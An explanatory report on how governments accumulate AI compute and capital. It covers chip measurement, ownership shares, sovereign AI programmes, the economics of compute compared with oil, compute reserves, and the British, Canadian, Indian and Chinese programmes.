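# National Accumulation of AI Compute and Capital

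## What AI compute is, who holds it, and why states want more

National accumulation of AI compute and capital is the effort by governments to bring both under national control. Compute means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them, and capital means shares in companies that design chips, operate data centres or build AI models. Governments build public supercomputers, invest through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds, which often hold a country's oil income), take equity in private firms, and lend money abroad so that foreign customers buy domestically made technology. Most of this activity began after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. No international agreement limits how much compute or capital a state may accumulate.

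### Chips, operations and gigawatts

Compute is the processing capacity that chips supply for building and running AI models. The main processor in a laptop works through varied instructions more or less in sequence. An AI chip performs many thousands of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up almost all of an AI model's computation. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games. Google designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Large models need more compute than any single chip can supply, so engineers wire thousands of chips into a cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the inputs to AI, defines a cluster in its *GPU Clusters* dataset as a collection of specialised chips that work together at high performance. The data centre is the building that houses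 the cluster, along with its power lines, cooling and network links.

Chip counts are a poor measure of AI compute because a recent chip does several times the work of one from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from that year. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second (8-bit arithmetic is coarse but precise enough for AI) by the H100's figure, roughly two quadrillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges a flaw in the unit, which is that it records peak speed, while the speed a chip reaches in practice depends on the job.

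Companies and governments often give the size of data centres in gigawatts, since electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The figure may cover the chips alone or the whole site, which draws roughly twice as much. The compute a gigawatt provides also depends on the chips, because newer ones do more per watt. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under a tenfold rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about seventeenfold over the same two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million.

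### Training, inference and weights

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly running text, images or other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and inference is each later use of that file, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Training a large model occupies one tightly connected cluster for weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model.

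*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion weights that a consortium led by SK Telecom built with government funding. The consortium trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which match the H100 in peak 8-bit speed. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was more than a thousand times as large, though OpenAI did not use it for just one model. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a government that budgets for one successful training run has probably budgeted for the smaller part of the work.

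Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and any number of people can run copies at once, while a chip does one job at a time. Some developers publish their weights, and many governments build on them. Of the 25 government-backed model projects whose base model CNAS could identify, 14 use the Llama family from the American company Meta. A country that adapts Llama to its own language avoids most of the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model.

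### Who holds the world's compute

The answer depends on whether one asks who owns the chips, who runs models on them, or where they stand. Ownership lies with a handful of American firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers", held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

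The companies that build the best-known models mostly rent their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch's world total was above 15 million. These five developers, all American or owned by American companies, thus used roughly 40% of the world's stock.

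According to CNAS, 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) is in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found about three-quarters of global cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, now have marginal shares. Epoch AI's dataset, *GPU Clusters*, covered only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Epoch AI thought the sample broadly representative but has since retired the dataset, and its newer work on chip ownership does not sort chips by country. The 90% figure is therefore a sound rough estimate for mid-2025 but a less reliable one for late 2026.

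Governments own a small and shrinking share of AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, according to Epoch AI, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. In May 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest known private one, xAI's Colossus.

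### Public money beside private money

Governments outside the United States and China have responded with what they call sovereign AI, meaning efforts to hold compute, models or data under national control. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project when a government makes a material public investment in domestic compute, models or data and explicitly ties it to national strategic interests. It requires a document, such as a contract or budget line, and an actual contribution, so a "strategic partnership" in a press release does not qualify. The size thresholds are low; where the budget is public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Hardware must be located in the country or its region, but the vendor may be foreign. The index excludes the United States and China.

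Under those rules, the index held 185 projects in mid-2026, of which 59% were for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists projects in 67 countries and the European Union, but 40% of those countries have just one. Spending is far more concentrated than the projects, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

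CNAS warns that this total mixes announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. This can matter a lot, as with Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud. The index lists it with a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips, or nearly $900,000 a chip. Epoch AI puts the hardware for a planned Oracle cluster of Blackwell chips at about $50,000 a chip. Unless the Abu Dhabi cluster is many times larger than stated, most of its budget pays for something other than chips.

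Private spending is far larger than state spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors at the end of October and arrives at $720 to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter alone the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. The IndiaAI Mission, India's national programme for compute and models, has a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). The four companies spend that much in half a day, and they spend the equivalent of South Korea's announced $75 billion in about a month. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, more than the $200 billion that Chatham House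 says the UAE has committed to AI infrastructure over an unstated period.

These comparisons set promises against actual spending, and most, but not all, of the companies' capital spending goes to AI. Private spending at this level may not last. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, in Financial Express, cites a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle, which found that they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 against $542.9 billion of cash from operations, the first such shortfall since 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Companies that spend more than their operations earn have to draw on reserves, borrow or find new investors, and a state with a surplus is an obvious candidate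 to invest.

All this limits what "national" accumulation can mean. The British government's AI plan, as Chatham House describes it, sorts compute into three tiers: what the state owns or allocates, what private firms own but keep in the country, and what foreign partners supply from abroad. Strictly, only the first tier is national compute. By that definition the United States government holds much less than American companies do, and the country's enormous lead mostly reflects where private firms chose to build. But a government also has legal power over private compute, and that power extends beyond its borders. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store overseas. Foreign companies can also run compute on a country's own soil. G42, an Emirati company, is building a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu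 Dhabi, and Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it on Nvidia chips. The cluster is therefore Emirati by location but American by operator and supplier.

### Why governments want more

CNAS names four motives, and Chatham House's survey of national strategies gives an example of each. Israel's motive is security. It invests in AI for military robotics and autonomous warfare and treats its technology sector as a defence asset as well as an export business. Japan, whose working population is falling sharply, expects an economic return, and its agreements with Nvidia aim to speed up AI adoption and encourage innovation by Japanese firms. South Korea worries that dependence on others leaves it vulnerable, and the strategist who leads its programme wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part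 depends on a foreign company or government. Indonesia wants models that handle its own languages and cultures, and a public–private partnership that included Nvidia produced Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for that purpose.

Most countries have several of these motives, and most of the evidence for them comes from official statements. The CNAS index includes a project only if its sponsors declare a sovereign purpose, so it cannot be used to measure how often governments buy compute for more ordinary reasons, such as attracting a data centre and its construction jobs.

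There is some behavioural evidence that states fear losing access to foreign AI providers. Training from scratch is the expensive way to get a model that nobody else controls, and CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Its researchers attribute the rise to this fear. Cheaper training or national prestige could also explain it, and the resulting models lag well behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

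A national data centre probably doesn't free a government from the risk of being cut off by a foreign supplier. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS argues that a government which builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies still depends on American technology, only at a different layer. That seems right, but depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on foreign models. A foreign company can switch off access to a model overnight, while chips already installed keep working after the supplier stops shipping, which gives the government time before they break or become outdated.

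Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, and not as self-sufficiency. Singh and Sengupta model the same idea mathematically. A government picks a degree of openness O between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, models and research). Openness brings benefits g·ln(1 + kO), which flatten out as O rises, and harm from exposure pO, which rises in proportion to O. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity λ to risk, the best choice between those limits is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k. A government that cares more about sovereignty, or fears exposure more, opens up less. The formula takes λp as given, but governments disagree mainly about its size, which depends on how likely a foreign supplier is to cut them off and how much that would hurt.

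### Outside international coordination

International coordination on AI compute or investment would mean an agreement among states to limit, report, pool or inspect it. No treaty limits how much compute a country may hold, requires governments to declare it, or divides it among countries. Partial arrangements exist, mainly in Europe, where governments pool money for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and for language models through OpenEuroLLM. These add to what the members hold without limiting it.

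Private researchers compile the world's inventory of compute. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and its totals for China exclude smuggled chips. Even for Google DeepMind, a well-studied lab, Epoch's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. CNAS tracks government projects in 67 countries, but not in the two that hold most of the compute.

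## How compute, data and model weights differ from oil as things to accumulate

Officials often explain the rush for compute by comparing it with oil. In December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, described compute and its minerals as the 21st century's counterpart to oil and steel. The much older slogan "data is the new oil" is usually credited to the British mathematician Clive Humby in 2006. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) includes two maps side by side, one published by the oil company Esso in 1942 and the other by Nvidia in 2024. In both, the company presents its own product as something that nations depend on.

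Yew and colleagues focus on the relationship between companies and governments, including the concessions under which foreign firms ran Middle Eastern oil fields. The comparison can be useful on that subject even if AI and oil have little else in common. Yew and colleagues also point out a limit to it, which is that oil companies paid governments for access to a resource in a particular place, whereas AI companies sell governments equipment and services and tell them that any country can "grow" AI at home. Besides where it comes from, a state that wants to accumulate either one needs to know whether it keeps its value in storage and whether holding it deprives anybody else.

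### Four tests

Four properties explain most of the differences between oil and compute, data and model weights as things to accumulate. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space. It is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Both terms come from the economics of public spending, and Romer (1990) points out in *Endogenous Technological Change* that rivalry depends on technology alone, while excludability also depends on law. A computer program is easy to copy, for example, but copyright and encryption may stop most people from copying it. A good is storable if its owner can put it aside and still get most of its value later. It is exhaustible if the world has a fixed stock that use runs down.

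The table applies these tests to oil and to six inputs to AI. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, and algorithms are the methods engineers use to design, train and run models.

| | Rival | Excludable | Storable | Exhaustible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Physically yes, but they lose about a third of their replacement value each year | No, factories make more |
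| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Mostly for hours, in batteries and reservoirs | Only where it comes from fuel |
| Data | No | Yes, while the holder keeps them private | Yes, but they age | Use does not run them down, though new text may run short |
| Model weights | No | Until a leak or a release | The file keeps, its value falls fast | No |
| Algorithms | No | Weakly, because people carry them | Yes, until someone finds better ones | No |

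Only oil passes all four tests. Two developers can train on the same text without using it up, but both can run out of text they have not used yet. In a 2024 estimate, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Text that only one government or company holds, such as health records or archives, would then become more valuable. Data also lose value with age. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) treats data as reusable in later periods, or "dynamically nonrival", but assumes that old data depreciate at a fixed rate.

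The table omits skilled engineers, who also matter and are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is tied to the person who has it, so training a second person costs as much as training the first. The same is true of knowing how to make ten thousand chips work together. A government can download a published algorithm, but it still has to hire engineers with that skill.

### Waiting with oil and waiting with chips

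In 1931, the American economist Harold Hotelling asked what the owner of a mine or an oil field gains by leaving it alone for a year. The owner can pump a barrel now, sell it at a net price p (the price minus the cost of pumping) and invest the money at an interest rate r, which leaves p(1 + r) after a year. Or the owner can leave the barrel in the ground and sell it at next year's net price. If owners expected that price to be below p(1 + r), they would all pump now, which would lower today's price and leave less oil for next year, until the two choices paid the same. If they expected it to be higher, they would hold back, and today's price would rise. So the net price of oil left in the ground should rise at the rate of interest, reaching p(1 + r)^t after t years.

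Actual oil prices don't follow the rule closely, because discoveries, cheaper drilling, wars and agreements among producers also affect them. But the rule does explain why waiting to sell can be reasonable, since the oil doesn't change and growing scarcity benefits whoever still has some.

Stockpiled chips become outdated because manufacturers keep making better ones. If performance per dollar improves at a rate g each year, money spent on chips T years early buys only 1/(1 + g)^T of the compute it would buy later. Epoch AI has the best current measurement of g. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, money spent three years early buys about 30% of the compute it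 would buy later, with a range of 22% to 40% across Epoch's interval.

If the interest rate is 3% above inflation, Hotelling's rule implies that oil in the ground worth $1 billion today should be worth about $1.09 billion in three years. By then, replacing $1 billion of chips stored today with others of equal performance would cost about $300 million.

The improvement came in bursts, so the loss depends heavily on when a government buys. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. A government that bought in early 2023 had lost little after eighteen months and a great deal after three years. The average also includes Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at the price those companies pay their manufacturers, which few governments can get, but Nvidia's own chips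 improved at about the same rate. In units based on the H100's 2025 price, performance per dollar rose from 0.80 for an H100 at the start of 2023 to 2.33 for the newer GB300 at the end of 2025, or about 47% a year.

An old chip's price reflects little of its loss in value. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell just 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but few people were still buying at that price. Quarterly spending on the H100 and the closely related H200 fell from about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025.

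Oil left in the ground can be pumped later, but an hour of unused chip time is lost. At Epoch's average rate, $1 billion of chips loses about $330 million of replacement value in the first year, or $900,000 a day, whether or not anybody uses them.

A state cannot build up compute once and then keep it. Suppose a government spends the same amount on chips every year, runs each chip for five years, and gets 49% more compute for its money each year. The newest chips then supply 38% of its compute and the oldest 8%. If it stops buying, other countries overtake it even if all its machines still work. Buildings and grid connections age much more slowly, and one site can house several generations of chips. A government that wants a lasting asset might do better to accumulate powered sites and buy chips only when it has work for them.

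Model weights can be stored as a file without degrading, but they lose value even faster than chips do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model to reach a given score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the fall must have other causes, presumably better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins. A government that stores a model for a year can therefore expect others to sell the same ability for a fifth to a tenth of the original price.

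### One design, any number of factories

A model does have one great advantage over a barrel of oil, because it needs to be made only once. Romer illustrates the effect on costs with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory with 100 workers that makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours, it might have had a 30-megabyte drive, and doubling every input would then have tripled the storage produced.

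Romer writes this as a production function F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs such as the design and X for rival ones such as factories and workers. Multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ, so F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). If a better design also raises output, then for any λ above 1, F(λA, λX) is greater than λF(A, X).

A firm that designs and makes drives cannot survive if it sells each one for what it costs to make one more, because its revenue would cover the factory and the workers but not the designers. It has to charge more, which it can do only if it stops rivals from copying the design. Much the same is true of AI companies, with weights in place of the design and inference chips in place of the factory. A developer pays the large cost of training once, and keeping the weights secret is a way to recover it.

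Suppose five governments each want a model that costs $1 billion to train, and each needs $1 billion of chips to run it. Working separately, they spend $10 billion. If they train one model together and each takes a copy of the weights, they spend $6 billion. The $4 billion saving comes entirely from training, because each government still needs its own chips to run the model.

If n states each face a training cost M and an inference cost C, sharing one trained model saves (n − 1)M out of a total of n(M + C). The saving becomes a smaller share of the total as use grows. If five states each face a training cost of $1 billion, sharing saves $4 billion. That is 40% of the total if each state spends $1 billion on inference chips, but 16% if each spends $4 billion. The five could instead pool the full $5 billion to train one model with five times the budget any of them could afford alone, and each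 would own a copy.

The five governments have reasons to refuse a shared model, since they would have to agree on what it should decline to do, which languages it should handle best, and how it should describe disputed borders. But a shared model is safer to depend on than a shared data centre. Once a state holds a copy of the weights, its partners cannot take it back, though they can withhold the next version. The government-backed projects that adapt Meta's Llama models already have this kind of arrangement. Meta paid for the training and decides whether to release another version.

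Data are also nonrival. Any number of firms can use the same million labelled images at once, whereas a kilogram of rice is gone once someone eats it. Jones and Tonetti (2019) examine the consequences in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They ask readers to imagine ordinary equipment working this way, so that every car worker could use the whole industry's machinery at the same time.

In their simplest model, each sale generates one piece of data. A firm's useful data are D = [αx + (1 − α)zN]Y, where Y is each firm's sales, N is the number of firms, x is the share of its own data that a firm may use, z is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight on its own data. Output per firm is proportional to the bracketed term raised to the power η/(1 − η), where η measures how much data matter to production.

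If the firms are five countries, with an equal weighting (α = 0.5) and an illustrative η of 0.05, the bracket is 0.5 when they share nothing and 3 when they share everything. This sixfold increase in useful data raises output by about 10%. But a country's records may be useful mainly at home, as speech recordings in a small language probably are. For such data α is higher, and at 0.9 sharing everything raises useful data by just over half and output by around 2%. So how much a state loses by not sharing its data depends on what the data are about. Medical images probably have a low α. Jones and Tonetti argue that software for diagnosing skin cancer would improve if it could learn from every hospital's patients rather than one network's.

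They warn governments that sharply limiting how firms use consumer data protects privacy, but that the loss from leaving a non-rival input unused may be greater than the privacy gain. A rule against sending data abroad would waste data in the same way, although a government may have security reasons for it that the model leaves out.

### How long secrecy lasts

A company can hoard a non-rival good. Non-rivalry only means that a copy takes nothing away from the owner, and whether anyone else gets a copy depends on excludability. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers is hoarding them quite effectively. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data too, for fear that selling them would help a competitor replace the seller. They also think that large datasets may be easier to guard than ideas, since an owner can encrypt data and monitor who uses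 them, while engineers change jobs and take ideas with them. By their definitions, a trained model is an idea, because it is a set of instructions. But it is stored as a very large file, so its owner can guard it much as it guards data.

That exclusivity can end if someone leaks the file. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked and appeared as a public download soon afterwards. Exclusivity can also end if a competitor publishes a model that is nearly as good, after rediscovering the same methods or learning them from people and papers.

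Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It compared models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

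Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag. Epoch uses a lenient test: it resamples the benchmark results repeatedly and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, three days before GPT-5.5. It scored 151.6, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, then eight months old, and well below GPT-5.5's 158.2.

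Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are consistent with this. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture showed a lag of about seven months. A state that keeps a model secret can therefore expect to lead anyone with an internet connection by perhaps half a year.

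The value of that lead depends on the use. Half a year could matter a lot to an intelligence agency trying to find software flaws before others do, and very little to a ministry translating documents. The lead also has a definite end, after which harmful abilities can become available to anyone who can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

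Anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes if each occupies 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes 35 of them, and answering questions takes additional memory. Weights stay secret for months, but a government that cannot buy enough chips is excluded for as long as the shortage lasts. A state that wants to hold others back therefore does better to restrict chips than weights, even though chips are a poor thing to stockpile.

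### Stockpiles and the idea of a compute reserve

Governments stockpile goods whose supply they do not trust. The United States has kept crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico since the 1970s, and members of the International Energy Agency follow shared rules on emergency oil stocks. The newest large US stockpile, Project Vault, is for minerals. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Unveils $12 Billion Mineral Reserve With Record Ex-Im Loan* (2026) describes it as an attempt to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

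Project Vault is an independently governed partnership that will store materials at sites across the United States, and most of its money is public. On 2 February, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the US government's export credit agency, announced a direct loan to the project of up to $10 billion (EXIM, 2026). EXIM normally lends to help foreign buyers purchase American goods. Private investors supply the rest of the project's money, nearly $2 billion according to EXIM's *Week in Review*. The first manufacturers to show interest included Boeing, GE Vernova and the disk-drive maker Western Digital. Fortnam (2026) reports in *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They Want More Details* that the manufacturers will choose which minerals to stock and will withdraw set amounts each year. They will also pay upfront fees, according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile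 project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*, which cites Bloomberg.

If a government spent $12 billion stockpiling chips instead of minerals, the chips would lose about $4 billion of replacement value in the first year at Epoch's average rate. Minerals can fall in price too, but new versions that do 50% more for the same money don't come out every year.

A stockpile can still be worth buying at a loss, however, as insurance. A government might fear that its chip supplier will cut it off within the next three years. If it stores chips now, in three years it will have 0.3 units of compute for every unit it could have bought by waiting. If it waits and the cut-off comes, it will have nothing. Storing chips therefore gives more expected compute only if the chance of a cut-off is above 70%. Compute would be worth more in a crisis, and if it were worth five times as much, the threshold would fall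 to about 32%. Some governments may think the risk is that high. But buying the chips now and using them is better than either storing or waiting, because the government gets three years of use from them and still has them if the supplier stops shipping.

A sensible compute reserve would therefore consist of chips already in use and a right to redirect them. The right could be a contract for priority access, under which a government pays a cloud company a yearly fee and the company runs the government's jobs ahead of other customers' in an emergency. Project Vault's terms would carry over fairly well, since its users say in advance what they will need and pay for the assurance of getting it. AI companies already offer something similar in peacetime. Yew and colleagues quote OpenAI's announcement of its Norwegian data centre, Stargate Norway, which promises Norway's start-ups and researchers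 priority access and offers surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe.

Priority contracts for compute have two weaknesses that oil reserves do not. When a government sells oil from its reserve during a shortage, it adds to the supply, whereas priority access only moves chip-hours from one user to another, so someone else's work stops. The contract also depends on the government's power over the company. If the chips are abroad, or the operator is subject to a foreign government, the company may be unable to honour the contract in the crisis it was meant for.

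Spare capacity avoids both problems but costs more. A government that held back a tenth of a $1 billion public cluster would lose about $33 million of replacement value on it in the first year. It could recover much of that by running work that can wait on the spare chips, just as electricity companies offer factories cheaper power in return for the right to cut them off. Training runs suit this well because engineers save the weights at intervals and can restart from the last copy.

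The right size for such a reserve depends on the emergency. Reserve chips can take over inference from a foreign provider within hours if the government already has a model to run on them. Replacing a lost model takes much longer. A reserve the size of the cluster that trained South Korea's A.X K1 would need ten weeks to train a new one, even if the training worked the first time.

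## How governments buy, site and share out national compute

A government that wants chips running in its own country has to fund and choose them, find a site with enough power, appoint an operator, decide who may use the machines, and replace them as they age. Programmes have run into trouble at each of these steps. Most of the examples below come from four countries with different approaches. Britain owns supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. Canada divides its money between public machines and subsidies for private ones. India pays part of the cost when its researchers and start-ups rent chips from private companies. China plans to join data centres across the country into one network.

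### What the four governments have promised

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, and up to £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh. The government wants the AIRR to grow from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, where one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol supplies nearly all of the 21 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, so reaching 420 would take about 110,000 such chips. OpenAI was using about fifteen times that many at the end of 2025.

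Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms use the British machines free of charge, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government expects private companies to build the vast majority of the country's compute, with the largest projects in designated AI Growth Zones. British researchers can also apply for time on European machines through the EuroHPC partnership.

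Canada launched its C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion pays for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million subsidises data centres that companies and universities build, and up to C$300 million helps smaller firms rent compute. The rental fund repays up to two-thirds of a firm's costs if the provider is Canadian and up to half if it is foreign. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models.

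India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and set aside about ₹45.6 billion, or 44% of the mission's budget, for compute. Private cloud companies bid to supply GPUs at an agreed hourly price, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill rather than buying the chips itself. The programme originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs but had signed up 18,693 by January 2025 and more than 38,000 by the end of that year. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply to use them at a subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly $0.75) an hour.

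China's programme is far larger and less settled. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes a draft plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on linked data centres. State telecoms firms such as China Mobile would run most of them, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The goals are to connect the country's scattered centres by 2028 and to spread AI in health care, transport and city management. Bloomberg gives no prices or access rules.

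China's industry ministry is also targeting a capacity of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). The ministry counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed, so its exaflops are not comparable with the British ones. Its June figure equals about 2.2 million H100s. Meeting the target requires growth of about 40% a year, whereas capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so the ministry either expects a sharp slowdown or has set an easy target.

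### Budgets

Governments often announce a supercomputer years before they buy it, and they may not have set aside the money. In October 2023, the British government chose Edinburgh to host an £800 million supercomputer project. Labour won the election the following July and shelved the project in August, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), saying the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Labour restored up to £750 million for the Edinburgh project in June 2025, after what *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) calls protracted arguments between the parties.

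Announcements can also overlap. In June 2026, DSIT, the department then responsible for science and technology, promised £750 million for a "new" national AI supercomputer, due in 2030, in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Vedomosti's *Британия вложит 750 млн фунтов в национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) reports that it will be at the University of Edinburgh. An earlier £750 million machine, also at Edinburgh, should open in 2027 and replace ARCHER2, which scientists use mainly for simulations. The different dates and purposes suggest two machines, but the identical price and host make it easy to count one of them twice. Canada's November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already provided for.

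The Chinese figures differ in who pays. Bloomberg's sources expected the $295 billion, or about 2 trillion yuan, to come mainly from government borrowing and state funds. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that on 31 July 2026 the state planning commission gave a figure of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks by 2030 and said that computing development relies mainly on companies. Both could be true, since Bloomberg's total leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the commission's "companies" could include state telecoms firms. Neither sum can safely be treated as a government budget.

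Britain's target of 420 exaFLOPS looks affordable if chips keep improving. The first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost about £250 million and provided 21 exaFLOPS. The remaining 399 must come from roughly £1 billion, so each pound has to buy 4.75 times as much compute as before. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises 49% a year, and at that rate the improvement would take almost four years. Buying everything in 2025 would have left Britain far short of its target, but the government plans to raise spending over time to more than £300 million in 2029, so much of the money should be spent late enough to benefit from better chips.

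### Chips and their vendors

The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners in the AIRR, alongside the public research funder and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. Critics of public compute worry about capture, in which suppliers influence what the state buys. A company that helps plan one machine is well placed to sell the next. At London Tech Week in June 2026, where ministers launched their hardware plan, AMD announced £2 billion of investment in Britain. It is also working with Cambridge on two publicly funded supercomputers, Zenith and Sunrise, according to ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition*.

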